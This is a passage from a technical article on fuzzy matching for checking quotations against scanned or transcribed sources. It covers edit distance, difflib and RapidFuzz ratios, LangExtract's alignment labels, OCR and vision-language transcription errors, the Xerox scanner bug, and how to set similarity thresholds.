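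This formula only works for texts of about the same length. A perfect copy of the committee's sentence has a similarity of 0.021 to a 3,000-character page that contains it, because turning the quotation into the page takes 2,937 insertions. If the quotation runs down the side of the table and the page along the top, the program can fix this by filling the top row with zeros, which lets the match start anywhere on the page without counting the earlier text as insertions. It then takes the smallest number in the bottom row, so the match can also end anywhere.

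### Counting what matches

Another approach is to count matching characters. Peters's documentation for *difflib*, a text-comparison module included with Python, defines similarity as 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. Scores range from 0 for texts with nothing in common to 1 for identical texts.

To find M, difflib looks for the longest unbroken stretch that the two texts share, then repeats the search on the text to its left and right. When the quotation lacks "not", the longest stretch runs from the space before "approve" to the full stop, which is 42 characters. To its left, difflib finds "The committee did", which adds 17. M is therefore 59 and T is 63 + 59, so the score is 118/122, or 0.967, compared with a Levenshtein similarity of 0.937 for the same change.

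Taking the longest matching stretch first does not always find the most matches, and the result can depend on which text comes first. In the difflib documentation's example, comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, but comparing "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5. The words share no stretch longer than one letter, so difflib picks the earliest match in the first word. When "tide" comes first, it picks the "t", which is the last letter of "diet" and leaves nothing to its right to match. When "diet" comes first, it picks the "d" and can still match the "e".

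RapidFuzz, a popular free library for comparing strings, avoids this problem in its basic ratio. The formula is equivalent to 2M/T, but M is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Programs compute this length with a table much like Levenshtein's. If the two pieces end in the same character, the cell's value is one more than its diagonal neighbour's; otherwise it is the larger of the values above and to the left. The resulting score is equivalent to one based on counting only insertions and deletions, so replacing a character counts as two edits.

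The calculation also works on whole words, which either match or do not. The committee's sentence has 13 words, counting numbers. With the wrong year, 12 of them match, so the score is 24/26, or 0.923. The bad scan also spoils one word and gets the same score. The quotation without "not" scores higher, at 24/25 or 0.960, because every word left in it is correct. Some programs divide M by the number of words in the quotation alone, a measure called coverage. The quotation without "not" then scores 12/12, because words missing from the quotation don't lower the score.

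### Common letters in long texts

A shortcut in difflib can badly distort scores for long texts. If the second text has at least 200 items, difflib labels an item "popular" when its repeats make up more than 1% of that text. In a text of 200 characters, a letter is popular once it appears four times, so most letters in ordinary English prose qualify. A match can extend across popular letters, but difflib only starts one from a rarer character, such as a capital or a digit. A quotation made up entirely of popular letters may therefore score 0 against a page that contains it word for word.

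In the 2009 Python bug report *difflib.SequenceMatcher not matching long sequences*, Mike Rotondo traced a failed match to this rule, which he found only by reading the code. The documentation now explains the rule, and since Python 3.2 programmers have been able to turn it off with the *autojunk* setting. A version of the documentation in the Chromium browser's code adds that difflib checks only the second text for popular items, so swapping the texts can again change the score. The rule causes fewer problems when difflib compares words, since few words other than "the" and "of" make up more than 1% of a long document.

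### Partial and word-set ratios

Quotations are usually much shorter than their sources, so RapidFuzz also has a partial ratio, which lines up the shorter text with different parts of the longer one and returns the best score. If the shorter text has at most 64 characters, as the committee's sentence just does, the library always finds the best position. For longer texts, it tries only positions suggested by stretches the two texts share. This is faster but may miss the best position, so a long, nearly accurate quotation can score lower than it should.

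Like a substring search, the partial ratio fully accepts a quotation that begins just after "not", giving it 100 out of 100. But it can also accept invented text that a substring search would reject, because it looks for the shorter text in the longer one, and the shorter text may be the source. Suppose a system has already narrowed the source down to the committee's sentence, and a model quotes that sentence correctly but adds "Two patients had died." The source is now the shorter text, and all of it appears in the quotation, so the score is 100 despite the invented deaths.

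A word-set ratio ignores word order and repetition. In RapidFuzz, it returns 100 whenever every word of one text appears in the other. The documentation gives the example of "fuzzy was a bear" and "fuzzy was a bear but not a dog", which score 100. The committee's sentence without "not" also scores 100 against the original, because the original contains all of its words.

RapidFuzz's word-sort ratio is somewhat stricter. It sorts the words of each text alphabetically and then compares the results character by character, so a missing "not" lowers the score. But both word-based ratios ignore the original word order, so "The committee overruled the minister" scores 100 against "The minister overruled the committee" on either one. This is useful for matching names in a database, where one record may have the surname first, but it makes both ratios unsuitable for checking quotations.

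The table applies four of the formulas to the five changes introduced earlier, with every score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Levenshtein similarity | 2M/T, characters | 2M/T, words | Word set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not " dropped | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| 1.5 becomes 15 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.923 | 0.992 |
| 2024 becomes 2021 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.923 | 0.984 |
| "committee" scanned as "cornmittee" | 0.969 | 0.976 | 0.923 | 0.976 |
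| "approve" hyphenated at a line break | 0.969 | 0.984 | 0.889 | 0.984 |

The tenfold dose scores at least as high as both harmless changes in every column.

These scores are for the text as written. Since version 3.0, RapidFuzz has not changed case or punctuation unless the programmer asks it to. One of its combined ratios scores "this is a word" against "THIS IS A WORD" at 21 out of 100 by default, but at 100 with preprocessing. Preprocessing also removes everything except letters and digits, so it would hide a missing minus sign, much as SQuAD's scoring script does.

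### Finding a passage and approving a quotation

A program can use fuzzy matching to find the part of the source that a quotation most likely came from, or to decide whether the quotation is accurate enough to accept. The formulas are the same for both, but a tolerance that helps when finding a passage can be dangerous when checking accuracy.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses fuzzy matching to locate the sentence in a prompt that led a model to write a given sentence. Models sometimes make small mistakes when they reuse information, such as writing "1953" for "1954", so the method links words whose Levenshtein similarity is at least 0.75. Two four-digit years that differ in one digit score exactly 0.75. Matching them is right for this purpose because the wrong year still shows where the sentence came from.

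Locating a quotation in its source can also help correct it. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) deals with systems that select passages from a document. Because language models sometimes alter the text they copy, the paper's method accepts a stretch of the source if its Levenshtein distance from the model's version, counted in words or similar units, is at most 15% of the version's length and never more than ten. If several stretches qualify, the method takes the closest. This allows one wrong or missing word in the committee's sentence, so a copy without "not" still matches the original. The system restores the "not" if it then prints the source's words, but it gives a false quotation if it prints the model's.

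*OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether a research paper's contributions are new, uses fuzzy matching to check quotations. A language model quotes earlier papers as evidence that someone has already done the work. The system compares the words of each quotation with the earlier paper using difflib, and counts the quotation as "verified" if a confidence score exceeds 0.6. Peters gives the same figure as a rule of thumb for a close match, but a close match can have the opposite meaning. The system withdraws any finding that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty if the finding has no verified evidence.

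A tool that locates quotations can end up certifying them too. *Quote Verification Algorithm* describes how the tool for interview researchers mentioned earlier works. The tool splits each document into overlapping windows and finds the most likely one with BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare words. It then uses difflib to trim the window to the quotation. It shows the quotation next to the passage, with up to 300 characters of context on either side and several scores, and a spreadsheet lists the least certain matches first. A researcher can then read both texts and decide.

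The same page also offers a paragraph for researchers to paste into their papers. The paragraph describes matches as "validated" if their scores exceed chosen thresholds, and mentions manual review only for low-confidence matches. A researcher who follows that procedure will never check a quotation with a single wrong digit, because it scores too high for manual review.

### How LangExtract finds its sources

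Google's *Introducing LangExtract* presents a free Python library that uses a language model to extract items such as drug names from a document, then maps each item to its exact character positions in the source. The text at those positions may differ from what the model wrote.

LangExtract lower-cases the source and the extracted texts, splits them into words and similar units, and tries up to three kinds of match. A contributor quoted the code for this step in documentation proposed in April 2026.

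| Stage | What it accepts | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The whole extraction, in one unbroken run | MATCH_EXACT |
| Prefix | An unbroken run from the extraction's first word | MATCH_LESSER |
| Fuzzy | Enough of the words, in order and close together | MATCH_FUZZY |
| None of these | Nothing | No label and no position |

For the exact stage, the library joins all the extracted texts, separated by a rare character, and uses difflib to find stretches they share with the source. An extraction is labeled exact if a stretch covers all its words. The comparison ignores capitalization and spacing, so it is looser than a character-for-character match.

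If the stretch begins at the extraction's first word but stops early, the library by default accepts it as a prefix match, however short it is. With the committee's sentence as the source, the version dated 2021 matches as far as "March", and the version without "not" matches only "The committee did". An accurate quotation compared with the bad scan matches only "The", because the next word is misspelt in the scan. All three get the label MATCH_LESSER, although the first misstates the date, the second reverses the decision and the third is faithful.

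An extraction reaches the fuzzy stage only if it has no match from its first word. Suppose the model quotes "committee did not approve the 1.5 mg dose" and the source has "cornmittee". The library first removes the final "s" from words of more than three letters, unless they end in "ss", so that "patients" matches "patient". This would also make "Roberts" match "Robert". The library then finds the longest common subsequence of words and applies two tests:

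- Coverage: the number of matching words divided by the number in the extraction must be at least 0.75.
- Density: the number of matching words divided by the length of the source stretch that contains them must be at least one third.

If "1.5" counts as one word, seven of the eight words match, so coverage is 0.875. The matching words are next to each other in the source, so density is 1 and the quotation passes. If the model had also changed the dose to 15 mg, six of the eight words would match. Coverage would be exactly 0.75 and density 6/7, so the quotation with the wrong dose would also pass and get the same label.

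The density test stops the library from assembling a match out of words scattered across a page, but it is lenient. Twelve matching words may be spread over 36 words of the source, so a match can skip 24 words, including a "not". The coverage test is strict, because it treats a misspelt word as a complete mismatch. The proposed documentation gives "Jon" matching "John" as an example of a fuzzy match, but the code it quotes compares whole words, so that extraction would have a coverage of 0 and fail.

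According to the release notes in NewReleases' *github google/langextract v1.3.0*, Google had just replaced an older fuzzy stage based on difflib with this version, mainly for speed. The older code is still available as an option.

An extraction may be labeled fuzzy even if every word is correct. Because difflib's matching stretches must come in the same order in both texts, an extraction that the model lists out of order can miss the exact stage. *Alignment and Spans* is a guide to an independent version of LangExtract in the programming language Elixir, which follows Google's version 1.6.0 but handles some cases differently. The Elixir version runs another exact search on each leftover extraction separately, which should catch many of the out-of-order ones. The guide recommends comparing the matched passage with the source again wherever the wording must be verbatim.

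Google's own introduction to LangExtract is less careful. It warns that a model may extract text from the examples in its prompt instead of from the document, and tells programmers to remove such cases by keeping only the results that have a position in the source, which it calls "grounded". This filter ignores the labels. It keeps the quotation that lost its "not", because "The committee did" has a position, and treats it the same as a perfect copy.

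Without the labels, a later program receives only the information that the library found something. If the program accepts the quotation on that basis, it is using the library as a verifier, with a rule that nobody would choose for that purpose, since a single matching word at the start may be enough. A programmer can avoid this by keeping the label, or by printing the source's words at the stored position instead of the model's, which would show the reader that the match covers only "The committee did".

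*GRACE* (2026), a project that builds a set of questions and answers about Canadian law, gives each quotation a label that distinguishes exact copies, copies that differ in spacing or formatting, quotations assembled from several genuine fragments, and quotations in which only some fragments are genuine. The researchers added the label for assembled quotations after finding that their model often joined the opening of a legal provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between, which can be a fair way to quote a statute. They remove any question with a quotation that is only partly genuine or has no support. An assembled quotation can still leave out a "not", but it keeps its label, so a reviewer can find it and read the omitted text.

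## How much noise do scanned and transcribed sources contain?

Fuzzy matching can tolerate a scanning error such as "cornmittee" for "committee". The tolerance a check needs depends on how many errors stored texts contain and whether most of them are misread characters like this one.

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of a page into text. A traditional OCR program finds the blocks of text on the page, separates the lines, and then identifies the characters in each line mainly from their shapes. It can make mistakes at any stage, such as running two columns together or reading a worn "e" as a "c". Because it relies so heavily on shapes, it often does little to favor real words over meaningless ones, and many of its mistakes look like misspellings.

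The usual measure of these mistakes is the character error rate (CER), which is the edit distance between the transcription and the true text, divided by the length of the true text. The word error rate (WER) is the same calculation with whole words. Reading "committee" as "cornmittee" in a sentence of 13 words and 63 characters takes two character edits and makes one word wrong, so the CER is 2/63, or 3.2%, and the WER is 1/13, or 7.7%. Reading 2024 as 2021 in the same sentence gives the same WER and a CER of only 1.6%. Neither rate reflects how much an error changes the meaning.

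Both rates also require a correct text to compare with, so researchers measure them on pages that somebody has transcribed by hand or on pages they made themselves. The owner of an ordinary archive usually has no such text and can only guess at its error rate.

### Misspellings and plausible words

Many organisations are replacing traditional OCR with vision-language models, which can transcribe the text in an image. The model chooses each piece of text based partly on the image and partly on what usually follows the words it has already written. This helps it read smudged letters, but it can also lead the model to write a likely word that is not on the page.

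*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recognition errors, such as reading an "e" as a "c" on a damaged page, from hallucinations, which are plausible text that the image contradicts or gives no evidence for.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) built a test called FaithC4 to measure how often models change the text they transcribe. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, they took 1,455 single-page passages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and turned the results into clean, legible page images. They then had 15 systems transcribe the images. The altered text was the correct answer, so a system made an error if it wrote "problem" where the page had "prbolem".

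The researchers altered words by shuffling the inner letters ("standard" became "sdanartd"), replacing every letter at random, or swapping letters for similar-looking ones (such as "rn" for "m"). The table shows how some of the systems handled shuffled English words. WER is for the whole page, and its rise is in percentage points over the unaltered page.

| System | Type | Rise in WER | Shuffled words transcribed wrongly (%) | Share of those errors that restored the original word (%) |
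|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| docTR | Traditional OCR | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General vision-language model | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General vision-language model | 1.94 | 3.37 | 23.99 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General vision-language model | 6.90 | 10.40 | 46.37 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Vision-language model trained for OCR | 3.42 | 4.81 | 58.63 |

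The last column gives the share of a system's errors in which it restored the original word, although Lee and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of all altered words. olmOCR-2-7B got 4.81% of the shuffled words wrong and restored the original in 58.63% of those cases, so it restored about 2.8% of the shuffled words. By the same calculation, InternVL3.5-4B restored about 4.8%, although its figure in the last column is lower.

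Even so, the traditional OCR tools Tesseract and docTR did not restore a single word. Neither did Gemini-3-Flash, so not all vision-language models do this. Greater size alone does not prevent it. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 9-billion-parameter model read unaltered pages much better than the 0.8-billion-parameter model, but shuffling the words raised its error rate by nearly as much as the smaller model's.

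The alterations also caused errors in the surrounding text. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on the original pages, but 2.93% of the unaltered words wrong on pages with shuffled words. A few typos on a page may therefore make the transcript less reliable even for the correctly typed words.

In a separate experiment, the researchers highlighted one word on each page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. When the word's letters had been shuffled, the model gave the original word instead in 4.9% of cases. It did so in 6.0% of cases when letters had been replaced with look-alikes, and never when they had been replaced at random. It restored 7.6% to 10.0% of shuffled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. The researchers also compared the model's internal representations of each shuffled word and its original, and 19 of the 20 restored words were in the quarter of cases where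 the two were most alike. The model does not seem to have overlooked the alterations, since it gave the altered words more attention than the originals in at least some layers.

Telling the model to copy everything exactly and correct nothing helped only partly. With this instruction, shuffled words raised Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate by 1.07 points instead of 2.04, but its error rate on unaltered pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

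FaithC4's English test omits much of what matters most in a quotation, including altered doses, dates and the word "not", because the researchers changed only words of at least four characters and skipped anything containing a digit. Their closest test used 150 real documents containing ten-character product codes, such as B0CNSR37BD, and counted a code only if every character was right. Vision-language models that worked directly from the page images had F1 scores, which reflect both missed and wrongly reported codes, between 35.25% and 93.79%. When an OCR system transcribed the pages first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes, the scores ranged from 74.48% to 99.11%. This comparison favours the two-step method, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much stronger than the small models that had to do both jobs. But the lowest scores are a reason for caution when a task needs exact strings without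 a predictable meaning, such as many doses and dates.

### A dictatorship's archive and old books

The FaithC4 pages were artificially clean. Gardella and colleagues tested 17 freely available systems on scans of 175 typewritten pages that an official human rights body had cleared for release. The scans came from the Berrutti Archive, a collection of more than 3 million microfilmed pages, mostly from the Uruguayan military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Historians and human rights investigators use the archive to establish what happened to particular people.

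The most accurate system was Qwen 3.6, a general vision-language model, running in its reasoning mode. Its median CER was 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best of the traditional programs, and 11.86% for Tesseract. But its mean CER was 11.17%, because it transcribed most pages well and failed badly on a few. The median alone therefore greatly understates the risk on any single page. Some of the models skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating the same few characters.

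Some of the smaller errors were worse for a historian. Although the vision-language models were prompted not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages, most of those shown one unreadable passage filled it with plausible words, which differed between models. The models also added names to lists of people, even where the list was legible. They replaced people with other people and one country with another, mostly where the page was easy to read.

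Such errors hardly affect the CER. On a page of 2,000 characters, replacing a six-letter surname adds at most 0.3 percentage points, less than seven misread commas would. The models also corrected spelling, though not consistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. Correcting a word can require a guess, since "avejas" is one letter away from both "abejas" (bees) and "ovejas" (sheep).

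Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but do not count them, so their study shows that names can be changed even when the CER is low, but not how often this happens. Privacy rules also limited them to systems they could run on their own computers, which excluded the leading commercial models.

The ranking of old and new systems varies. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five vision-language models with two traditional programs on 90 pages of Ancient Greek and 140 pages of Arabic from printed books. The traditional program Kraken, in versions trained on similar books, had the lowest median CER in Arabic and tied for the lowest in Greek. The other traditional program, Tesseract, was trained mainly on modern or artificial print and was the worst of all in Arabic.

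| Source | Lowest CER (%) | Highest CER (%) | Most accurate system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean English pages from FaithC4 | 0.04 | 0.7 | LightOnOCR-2-1B |
| Uruguayan microfilm | 1.72 | 20.70 | Qwen 3.6, with reasoning |
| Ancient Greek books | 4.1 | 8.0 | Kraken and LightOnOCR-1B |
| Arabic books | 3.1 | 24.6 | Kraken |

The figures for the English pages are approximate, and the others are medians. The studies normalized their texts differently before counting errors, so small differences between rows mean little. But the error rates vary too widely for a single "OCR noise" allowance to suit every source. An allowance suited to the Uruguayan archive would be far too generous for a clean English page. Error rates also depend as much on the program as on the document.

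Karamolegkou and colleagues also altered Greek and Arabic text before turning it into page images, much as in FaithC4. Reordering the words had little effect on any system. Altering the characters raised the traditional programs' median CER by 2.53 to 6.05 percentage points, and the vision-language models' by 10.55 to 42.45. In both languages, the least affected model did worse than the more affected traditional program.

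This looks like the same tendency to repair text, although the researchers note that the models may just be bad at reading unfamiliar sequences of letters. They measured how much the image contributed to each piece of text by comparing the probability the model gave it with and without the image. When olmOCR-2-7B substituted a whole Greek word, the image contributed less than it did to ordinary misreadings, as one would expect if the model were guessing. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image contributed more to whole-word substitutions than to ordinary misreadings. A fluent wrong word can therefore be either a misreading of the page or a guess from context, and it is impossible to tell which from the transcript alone.

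The researchers tried having a language model correct the transcripts without seeing the scanned pages. This significantly improved the Greek transcripts from four of the seven systems but made the Arabic transcripts from six of them worse. Even where the corrections helped, the text could still contain a likely word in place of the printed one, because the model couldn't check the page.

### The Xerox scanners that changed numbers

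A scanner can corrupt a source before any software tries to read it. The German computer scientist David Kriesel reports in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that a Xerox WorkCentre changed the room sizes on a construction plan scanned in July 2013. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres (TechCentral.ie, *Xerox scanners found to sometimes alter numbers*, 2013). In the scan, both 21.11 and 17.42 had become 14.13 (Cluley, *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents*).

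OCR was switched off, so the errors came from how the scanner compressed the page image. It cut the image into small patches, roughly one per character or group of characters, and grouped similar patches together. It then stored one patch from each group and used it in place of the others. When the matching was too loose, it put a 6 and an 8 in the same group and replaced one with the other.

This is a fuzzy match with a badly chosen threshold, applied to pixels instead of letters. A 6 and an 8 in small type differ by a few pixels, but so may two impressions of the same 6. The software treated some different digits as noisy copies of each other. These errors were harder to notice than the blurs and broken letters of ordinary bad scanning, because each wrong digit was a clean copy of a real one from elsewhere on the page.

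The image format, JBIG2, also allows a safer method. The software can reuse a similar patch and store the difference between that patch and the original, which lets it restore the page exactly. Kriesel concluded that Xerox had left out this correction step. A quotation checker can similarly use a fuzzy match to find a passage and then show the source's own words.

People noticed the errors only because the numbers were inconsistent. One room on the plan was labelled as about 22 square metres, while a much larger room next to it was labelled as 14. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, which stood out because the figures were in ascending order. A wrong dose in a medical record might have no related figures nearby to compare it with.

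Xerox (2013) acknowledged on 13 August that characters could change, but said this was unlikely for normal office documents at the factory settings. It blamed "stress documents", which had small type or stray pixels, or had already been scanned several times. Kriesel had already reproduced the problem at the factory compression setting and a higher resolution than Xerox recommended. According to his timeline, the company confirmed on 12 August that an eight-year-old software bug could affect every compression mode. Xerox soon released patches that turned off the pattern matching, but these could not repair the files people had already made, on what Kriesel estimated were hundreds of thousands of machines.

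An OCR program could read 14.13 from such a scan with a CER of zero, measured against the scan, and a quotation of the wrong area would pass an exact match.

### Speech transcripts

Sound recordings raise similar problems, and there may also be no single correct written version. McCammon (2025), in *TimeStampEval*, wanted to build an automated podcast from speeches in the U.S. Congress. A language model picks quotations from the Congressional Record, the lightly edited official account, and a program must find them in an automatic transcript of the audio to cut out the right clip.

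The official text and the transcript often differ even when both are reasonable. The official text may have "Rule XX" where the transcript has "Rule 20", or "U.S." where it has "United States". Speech recognition software may turn "LGBTQ+" into a string of separate letters. It also confuses words that sound alike, ends sentences after "Mr.", and sometimes leaves out words it recognizes with low confidence. These omissions are the most dangerous errors for a faithfulness check, since a sentence that is missing a "not" is still fluent.

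McCammon tested whether models could find a quotation despite such differences, using 60 passages of one to ten sentences from a four-hour session of the House of Representatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each passage, changing punctuation, abbreviations, filler words and some vocabulary but keeping the meaning. The altered passages had an average Levenshtein similarity of 91% to the originals. The committee's sentence without its "not" scores 93.7%, so a sentence that reverses a decision can be closer to its source than the average harmless variant is.

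The models had to return the exact start and end times of each passage, either from the whole transcript of 2,772 sentences or with the help of a fuzzy matcher. The assisted method works as follows:

1. RapidFuzz compares the quotation with each sentence of the transcript and keeps up to three that score above 70%.
2. It also runs a partial match against the whole transcript as one string, which helps with short quotations.
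3. The program adds several neighbouring sentences to each candidate and merges any that overlap.
4. A language model reads the resulting extracts, four at most, and picks out the passage.

| Model | Correct times from the whole transcript (%) | Correct times with the fuzzy matcher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 84.4 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.2 | 97.8 |
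| GPT-5 nano | 72.2 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.1 | 90.0 |

The matcher helped the weakest model most, mainly by reducing its input from thousands of sentences to about 20. It also halved the average response time and cut the average cost of a correct answer from about 5.5 cents to less than half a cent.

These results show that the method is good at finding passages, but not whether it can verify them. Every altered passage kept its meaning, so the test would not have penalized a system that ignored a missing "not". McCammon also tested absent quotations by searching one day's transcript for sentences from the next day's. The three GPT-5 models never reported a match. The Gemini models sometimes did for longer passages, and Flash-Lite did so in 22.2% of the ten-sentence cases. That test used whole sentences from another debate, which are much easier to reject than a real sentence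 with one word changed.

This hardly matters for the podcast, because the listener hears the speaker's actual words. The 91% similarity is also not an error rate for real speech transcripts, because Gemini made the changes and the study did not compare the transcript with a corrected one.

### Quoting from a faulty transcript

Fuzzy matching designed for errors like "cornmittee" is suited to sources where errors leave most of each word intact, as they often do in traditional OCR. Vision-language models also make many small errors, and in the Greek books between 37% and 57% of their mistakes involved only accents and similar marks. But on many pages the best of these models make fewer errors overall than traditional OCR, and more of their remaining errors are wrong words that are complete and correctly spelt.

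Suppose such a model transcribes "committee" as "commission". An accurate quotation from the page then differs from the transcript by five edits, compared with two if the transcript had "cornmittee", and may fail a check that would have allowed the misspelling.

By contrast, a language model that works from the transcript copies the erroneous sentence "The commission did not approve the 1.5 mg dose", and the quotation passes an exact match. A stricter comparison cannot expose the error, because the quotation and the stored text both contain it.

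Finding a transcription error requires checking the text against the page image or the recording. A second transcription by a different kind of system might show where to look. Gardella and colleagues think that traditional programs and vision-language models may fail in different places, but they have not yet tested this. Comparing transcriptions could still miss the error in the Xerox scans, because both systems could read 14.13 and only the paper plan would show that the room was 21.11 square metres.

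## Can one similarity threshold separate noise from a changed number?

The usual reason to set a similarity threshold below 100% is to allow for scanning errors, but the same tolerance can also let a changed digit pass. The resulting harm can be calculated from the source's error rate, the length of the quotation and the threshold.

### What a 95% threshold accepts

With Levenshtein similarity, a quotation of L characters passes a threshold t if

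edits ≤ (1 − t) × L

At a threshold of 95%, a 200-character quotation may differ from its source by ten edits, of any kind and anywhere in the text.

Suppose the stored source is a scan with a character error rate of 2%, slightly worse than the best system's median on the Uruguayan microfilm. A 200-character passage then contains four errors on average. If each error takes one edit and errors occur independently, their number roughly follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events:

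probability of k errors = e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ ÷ k!

An exact match accepts an accurate quotation only if the stored passage has no scanning errors, which happens 1.8% of the time. The fuzzy match allows ten edits, so it accepts the quotation if the passage has ten or fewer errors, which happens 99.7% of the time. Changing a digit in the quotation uses one edit and leaves nine for scanning errors, so the quotation still passes 99.2% of the time. Dropping "not " uses four edits and leaves six, so the quotation passes 88.9% of the time.

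| Threshold | Edits allowed | Honest quotations accepted (%) | Accepted with one changed digit (%) | Accepted without "not" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 99% | 2 | 23.8 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| 98% | 4 | 62.9 | 43.3 | 1.8 |
| 97% | 6 | 88.9 | 78.5 | 23.8 |
| 96% | 8 | 97.9 | 94.9 | 62.9 |
| 95% | 10 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 88.9 |

A threshold of 97% is a tolerable compromise for detecting a missing "not", since it rejects about three quarters of the quotations with that error and 11% of honest ones. No threshold in the table works for a changed digit. Even at 98%, where more than a third of honest quotations fail, 43% of quotations with a wrong digit pass.

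If 20 of 1,000 quotations of this length have a changed digit, the exact match stops all 20 but accepts only about 18 of the 980 honest ones. The 95% fuzzy match accepts about 977 honest quotations and, on average, 19.8 of the 20 altered ones. Altered quotations make up 2% of what it accepts, the same share as before the check. If the 20 had lost a "not" instead, about 18 would pass the fuzzy match.

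### Longer quotations and uneven errors

The number of permitted edits grows with the length of the quotation, but changing a digit is always one edit. The next table uses the same 2% error rate and 95% threshold.

| Length in characters | Edits allowed | Honest, exact match (%) | Honest, fuzzy match (%) | One changed digit, fuzzy match (%) | Without "not", fuzzy match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
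| 20 | 1 | 67.0 | 93.8 | 67.0 | 0.0 |
| 63 | 3 | 28.4 | 96.1 | 86.6 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 13.5 | 98.3 | 94.7 | 40.6 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.8 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 88.9 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.03 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | 99.6 |

The committee's sentence has 63 characters, so losing "not " always lowers its similarity score below the threshold. When the sentence is part of a 200-character quotation, the check usually misses the same loss. A fixed limit on the number of edits would prevent this, but even with a limit of one, a changed digit would still pass.

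Very short quotations can also match by chance. According to Eve's *Quote Verification*, a help page for an AI tool used by lawyers, the tool therefore does not check quotations of fewer than 20 characters. This is sensible, but it leaves a quotation like "15 mg dose" unchecked.

The least realistic assumption in these tables is that errors occur independently, because in practice they cluster on pages that are hard to read. *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (Wu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes a page scanned so poorly that a tolerant comparison failed to match an essentially correct extract to the reference text. Wu, Shu and colleagues found such failures especially in footnotes and dictionary entries, where the type is harder to read.

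A single threshold works less well when errors cluster on certain pages. Suppose nine passages in ten come from good pages with an error rate of 0.5%, and the tenth comes from a page with a rate of 15.5%. The average is still 2%. For 200-character quotations, the 95% threshold allows ten edits, which is more than quotations from the good pages require, so practically all of them pass, altered or not, while practically all quotations from the bad page fail because they contain far more than ten errors.

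### Costs and base rates

Every threshold produces some errors, so a designer has to decide which kind matters more. That depends on how much harm each kind does and on how many quotations are altered.

Take the 200-character quotations again. To differ from the stored source by d edits, an honest quotation needs d scanning errors, but one with a changed digit needs only d − 1. Dividing the two Poisson probabilities gives a simple result:

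probability of d edits if altered ÷ probability of d edits if honest = d ÷ 4

Ten edits, the most that a 95% threshold allows, therefore multiply the odds of an altered digit by only 2.5. If 20 quotations in 1,000 have an altered digit, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to about 1 to 20, so a quotation with ten edits is still about 95% likely to have no altered digit.

To minimize the total penalty for errors, a check should reject a quotation when the odds that it is altered, multiplied by the penalty for a false accept, exceed the penalty for a false reject. The table shows this rule applied to the 1,000 quotations, with a penalty of 1 for each false reject.

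| Cost of one false accept | Best limit on edits | Total cost at that limit | Cost of accepting everything | Cost of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 399 | 400 | 980 |
| 49 | 4 | 789 | 980 | 980 |
| 100 | 1 | 927 | 2,000 | 980 |

If a false accept is 20 times as harmful as a false reject, the best threshold reduces harm by less than one unit compared with having no check. If it is 100 times as harmful, as it might be with drug doses, the best threshold reduces harm by only about 5% compared with rejecting every quotation unread. The similarity score is most useful between these two ratios, but even there it reduces harm by only about a fifth.

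The share of altered quotations matters as much as the costs. At a cost of 20, the best limit would fall from nine edits to one if one quotation in ten had a changed digit instead of one in fifty. A threshold tuned on a model that often alters quotations may therefore be too strict for one that rarely does, even if both quote from the same scans.

### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

To limit both kinds of error, a designer can use two thresholds, accepting quotations above the upper one, rejecting those below the lower one and sending the rest to a person. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter gave the classic account of this approach in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), on deciding whether records in two files describe the same person. Their method sets the two thresholds from the error rates the user will tolerate and keeps the group in between as small as possible.

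With edit counts, that group is very large. Suppose a check accepts 200-character quotations with at most one edit, rejects those with ten or more and sends the rest to a reviewer. It would wrongly accept fewer than one of the 20 quotations with a changed digit and wrongly reject about eight honest ones. But the reviewer would have to read about 900 of the 1,000 quotations to find 19 altered ones, which is almost as much work as reading them all.

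Fellegi and Sunter's method can do better because it compares records field by field, such as by surname and date of birth, instead of starting from a count of edits. It weights each agreement or disagreement by how much more often it occurs among true matches than among false ones. The rarer a disagreement is among true matches, the more it counts against a match. Reviewing the remaining cases is worthwhile if the score separates most of the easy ones.

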